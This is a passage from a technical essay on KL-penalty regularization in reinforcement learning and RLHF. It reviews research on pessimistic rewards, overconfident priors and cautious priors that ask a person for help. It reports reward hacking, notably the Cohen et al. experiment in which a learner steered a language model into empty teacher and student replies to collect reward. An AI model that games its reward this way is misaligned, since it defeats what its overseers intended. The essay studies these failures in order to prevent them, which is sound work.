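| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 nats | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 nats | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

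Without a penalty, the ordinary reward led to a collapse, while the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, a known reward served as the ground truth. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the KL penalty and 92.8 for a method based on chi-squared. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, states its conclusion in the subtitle, "KL Regularization is Not Necessary", and reports that the pessimistic reward had little of the usual bias toward long replies.

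The results support that claim for protection against reward-model errors on these two tasks. A policy 114 nats from its reference was as good as one 9 nats away, so a large divergence does not by itself indicate failure. But on summaries, the advantage over the ordinary KL penalty was only 0.6 percentage points. The prior still plays a large part, since replies sampled from it are used to train the reward model to be pessimistic, and a copy of it provides the standard of comparison. The theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose outputs are well represented in the human comparisons.

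No single method is best across the newer comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when choosing the best of several replies. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on familiar text, then lowers a reply's score when the prediction is poor. This method was more resistant to reward hacking than a chi-squared method for choosing replies. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that combining several reward models increased true reward only to a limited extent and had a poorer worst case than their own method. Ackermann and colleagues found that their gradient penalty had its clearest advantage over the KL penalty when the reward model was weak. With their strongest reward model, periodically resetting the prior worked slightly better.

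These tests all measure qualities that the reward was meant to capture, so they do not show whether a pessimistic reward can replace the prior when the feedback leaves part of the task unspecified. Pessimism lowers the score of unfamiliar outputs, which may indirectly preserve some of the prior's behaviour. But if two familiar kinds of summary receive the same pessimistic score, then without a KL penalty, nothing in the training objective preserves the prior's odds between them.

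## When the prior is wrong or silent

Preserving the prior's odds between equally rewarded outcomes helps only if those odds are good. If the imitated pilots had hovered five times as often as they landed, the fine-tuned lander would too, whatever β is.

The prior can also lack the same information as the feedback. For example, some landers trained by Pronovost and colleagues hit the ground under a rule that covered only sideways position. Changing β cannot supply information missing from both the prior and the feedback.

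### Actions the prior almost never takes

Suppose the right action has a probability of one in a million under the prior. At β = 0.1, its reward must be about 1.4 units higher than that of the alternatives for the optimal policy to take it half the time. Lowering β to 0.01 cuts this gap to 0.14. But the learner must try the action before it can be rewarded for it, and at the start of training that takes a million attempts on average, whatever the value of β.

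If the prior gives an action zero probability, the ordinary penalty rules it out. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the reversed penalty, KL(π0 ‖ π), stays finite when the policy takes such an action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy still gives the action zero probability if β is 1 or more, because the penalty exceeds any possible gain. But at β = 0.1, an action that earns 1 when everything else earns 0 would get 90% probability. With a small β, the reversed penalty can therefore allow actions that the demonstrators never took, including both good actions and exploits.

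### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

For a robot, the prior is often a network that outputs a mean action and a variance for each state. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions, so it constrains the variance only in states that the demonstrations cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined such a prior on a simulated door-opening task with a five-fingered hand. The variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere, so the prior was most certain where it had no data.

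For Gaussian policies, the penalty for a given difference in mean actions is inversely proportional to the prior's variance. A difference of 0.2 adds 2 nats when the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 and 200 nats when it is 0.01. The gradient that pulls the learner toward the prior's mean also grows a hundredfold. Reducing β a hundredfold to offset this growth far from the demonstrations also makes the pull a hundred times weaker near them, where the prior is worth copying.

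Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the mean actions at those of a policy that earned 60% of the best return and changing only the variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and gradients grew very large, training became unstable and returns fell. Variances below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

Rudner and colleagues fix this by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action from the demonstrated actions in similar states. Its variance grows with distance from the demonstrations, so the penalty weakens where no demonstrations are nearby. To test whether the variance made the difference, they gave several priors the same mean actions, which on their own opened the door about 80% of the time. The fine-tuned policies reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process's variance,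 but at most 20% with variances from standard methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, and later got worse with those methods.

The network priors in these tests already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. A minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but far from the data the penalty still pulls the learner toward a poor mean action. The fixed-width Gaussian in RIFT has the same problem.

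The Gaussian process takes more computing time. With 15,000 data points, a training cycle on HalfCheetah took 47 seconds instead of 12. But a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen on that task, and using just one would cut the time to 16 seconds. Rudner and colleagues leave tasks with camera images for future work.

A very wide prior contains little information. This was harmless in the door task because the reward indicated whether the door was open. But if the reward leaves part of the task unspecified, a prior that becomes wide in unfamiliar states won't specify that part in those states either.

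### Probability left on unfamiliar behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a very good predictor of a trusted person cannot rule out an action just because the person has not taken it yet. The predictor therefore assigns some probability to actions the person would never take, and a learner trained to maximise reward can come to take those actions often.

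Training the prior to imitate the person makes KL(person ‖ prior) small, and the penalty keeps KL(learner ‖ prior) small, but KL(learner ‖ person) can still be infinite. Suppose the person never takes an action that the prior gives a probability of 0.5%. KL(person ‖ prior) can be as low as 0.005 nats, and KL(learner ‖ prior) is zero if the learner copies the prior exactly. But KL(learner ‖ person) is then infinite, because the learner sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

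The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised predictor that uses every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour. Each hypothesis is a program whose initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts actions that earn the learner reward. The variant's program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the search for rewarding actions. Past behaviour is no evidence against the variant, because both programs have made the same predictions so far.

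If the extra code takes n bits, the variants keep at least a 2^−n share of the total weight. A learner that waits for the event and then pursues near-maximal reward therefore diverges from the prior by at most n·ln 2 nats, however long it continues. For 500 bits, this bound is 347 nats. At β = 0.1, the total penalty is then at most about 35 units of reward, which a gain of 0.01 per step would offset in less than 3,500 steps. With a larger β, the gain only has to be larger or last longer.

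More demonstrations help very little, because they only make the learner wait for a more unusual event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite developers' enormous datasets.

The problem does not seem to be specific to KL divergence. A designer could instead limit total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. The learner would then raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the prior were a perfect copy of the person.

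### The silent teacher

The theorem's predictor would take far too much computation to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. Their prior was Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rated the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the learner received that rating as its reward. They built the learner so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, instead of choosing a β.

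With a KL budget of 20 nats, the learner learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The learner also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines once a transcript contained several. With 10 nats, the learner managed this strategy only part of the time.

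GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat learner's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat learner's in 85%. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average divergence per token fell.

As in the sentiment task, a KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the prior produces about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the learner was further from real conversations than from Mixtral's predictions. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and web text also contains blank forms and templates in which nothing follows the speakers'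 names.

The experiment supports the claim that a learner can steer a predictive model into simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small KL penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is always simple to describe. The conference version of their paper, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory predicts.

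### A prior that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious prior. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that is still plausible given the data.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drift | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Climb | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

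The last column adds up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the system asks a person what to do. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious prior never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a learner within 10 nats of this prior is also within 10 nats of the person. The paper summarises the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

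Nobody can yet compute this prior for a realistic task, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. They suggest approximating the set of hypotheses with several separately trained models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The system also needs a person available to help, although the theory shows that requests for help become rare over time. It may never use a good strategy that the person would not have considered.

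Under uncertainty, Rudner and colleagues loosen the penalty and Cohen and colleagues tighten it, because they make different assumptions about the reward. Loosening makes sense when the reward reliably indicates success, as in the door task, because the learner can then find good actions for itself. If very high reward is likely to mean that something has gone wrong, tightening makes more sense, because following the reward is riskiest in unfamiliar situations.

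### Several priors at once

A designer who distrusts one prior can penalise divergence from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. If prior i has weight w_i and the weights add up to 1, the penalty β·Σ w_i·KL(π ‖ π_i) has the same optimum as a penalty toward a single prior proportional to

π_1^(w_1) · π_2^(w_2) · …

The penalty Σ w_i·KL(π ‖ π_i) combines the priors into a weighted geometric mean, so if any prior gives an action zero probability, the combination does too. With the reversed penalty, Σ w_i·KL(π_i ‖ π), the combined prior is the ordinary weighted average, which gives an action nonzero probability if at least one prior does.

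Suppose two priors have equal weight, and one gives an action a probability of 0.3 while the other gives it one in a million. The ordinary average is 0.15, and the geometric mean, before rescaling, is about 0.0005. Averaging helps if the action is right and was missing from the second prior's training data, while the geometric mean helps if the action is harmful and the first prior learned it from bad examples. The designer has to know what is wrong with each prior to choose between them, because the formulas can't distinguish these cases.

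Neither combination corrects a mistake that all the priors share, and priors that learned from similar data are likely to share mistakes. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether using several priors improves a trained model.

### Replacing the prior during training

Resetting the prior to the current policy each round lets the learner move far from a weak starting model while keeping a strong penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why this can work better than one weak penalty toward the original prior. They prove that ordinary gradient training can make a policy extremely unlikely to produce a best-scoring reply, even while the average reward rises. In their construction, the starting model produces one in at most six attempts on average, yet training can take exponentially many steps to recover.

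A small example shows how the decline can begin. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and makes up 17% of replies, another earns 0.9 and makes up 50%, and the rest are split equally among a hundred wrong answers that earn 0. The gradient changes an answer's score in proportion to how often the policy produces it. The score of the 0.9 answer rises about twice as fast as that of the best answer, so the best answer's share shrinks at first.

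A penalty toward the original prior does not prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward. A penalty that weak has little effect until the best replies have almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues prove that, with resets, if every round comes close enough to its optimum, the policy's probability of writing a best-scoring reply never falls below half the starting model's for most prompts.

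The number of samples required for the guarantee on resets still grows in proportion to the average number of attempts the starting model takes to produce a good reply. If that average is a million instead of six, the required number of samples is about 170,000 times larger. Resets therefore preserve good replies that the prior already produces, but do not add ones that it almost never produces.

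Resets don't correct a wrong preference between equally rewarded behaviours either. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to more accurate reward scores, not to a better prior. In line with this, adding resets to direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies without a reward model, changed the win rate by less than two percentage points at every model size.

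Another option is to improve the prior before reinforcement learning starts. *Scaling Up RL* observes that the case for dropping the KL penalty often applies to models that have not had supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own starting model had.

### Weights that vary by state

If the prior is good in some situations and bad in others, the penalty's strength can vary too. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small language model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. Most errors came at a few tokens where the model treated the longer number as a shorter one. The model was less certain at these tokens, by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

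Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty on each token by the prior's certainty raised to a power. A certainty of 0.87 raised to the tenth power is 0.25, so a modest drop in certainty can remove most of the penalty. The model learned eight-digit addition much better than with the standard penalty, which kept pulling the critical tokens back toward their original probabilities. They acknowledge that their method does not handle an overconfident prior. With the robot priors that Rudner and colleagues studied, the method would make the penalty strongest where the prior is least reliable.

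*MGE-PO* (2026) uses a milder version for mathematical reasoning. It multiplies the usual penalty by 1.2 at tokens where the model has no uncertainty and by 0.8 at tokens with twice the average entropy. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead makes the penalty strictest on the tokens that matter most to the reward, because over-optimisation is most likely there. The choice again depends on whether the designer trusts the reward or the prior more at the tokens that matter.

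*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the pull toward the prior's probabilities with a boundary around the prior's high-confidence outputs. The learner can concentrate on correct answers inside the boundary without a penalty. But the boundary does not rank the outputs inside it, so it gives little help in choosing between outputs with equal reward. The method also cannot reach a good answer outside the boundary.

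In *Soft Action Priors*, Centa and Preux give the learner the prior's log-probability as a bonus, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for each state. They learn the weights from experience instead of computing them from the prior's certainty, adjusting them to reduce errors in the predicted return. They tested this in a thousand small mazes with priors from trained agents, but made the priors favour the worst actions in a few important states.

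Three bad states were enough to make fixed-weight methods learn more slowly than a learner with no prior, although an agent typically visited about 130 states during training. Learned weights kept the prior useful with three bad states and made learning much more robust with five or ten. The weights only partially separated good advice from bad. They started at 0.5 and, with three bad states, averaged 0.30 in those states and 0.43 elsewhere.

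This method can learn to ignore a bad prior only if following that prior lowers the return, as it did in the mazes, where a bad prior led the agent away from the goal. If the prior favours hovering and the supervisor scores hovering and landing equally, the returns contain no evidence against the prior, so the method cannot learn weights that ignore it.

### What more feedback can repair

When two behaviours earn equal reward, more informative feedback can make the learner favour the one that is less common under the prior. If the prior hovers five times as often as it lands, the supervisor must make landing worth over β·ln 5 more than hovering before the learner lands more often than it hovers. That threshold is 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.80 at β = 0.5. A smaller β makes such feedback more effective, but it doesn't change the ratio of landing to hovering while their rewards are equal. A smaller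 β also makes the learner more vulnerable to errors in the reward, including the rare, enormous errors of a heavy-tailed reward.

| Defect in the prior | Effect of changing β | Feedback that can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the feedback's blind spot | Adds no information about the hazard | Penalties for the missing hazard |
| Favours the worse of two tied behaviours | Leaves their odds unchanged | A reward difference above β times the log-odds |
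| Almost never takes the right action | A smaller β lowers the reward needed, but not the initial search | A demonstration of the action |
| Is overconfident in unfamiliar states | Scales good and bad advice together | Demonstrations in those states |
| Leaves probability on actions the person would never take | A larger β raises the gain needed to exploit them | A person's answers when the system is unsure |

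The kind of feedback matters as much as the amount. A person giving feedback through scores has to wait for the learner to try a rare action, but one giving demonstrations can show it immediately. To find a blind spot, someone must first suspect that it exists. Merker and colleagues' robot can query its teacher about features the teacher neglected, but only if its designer included those features.
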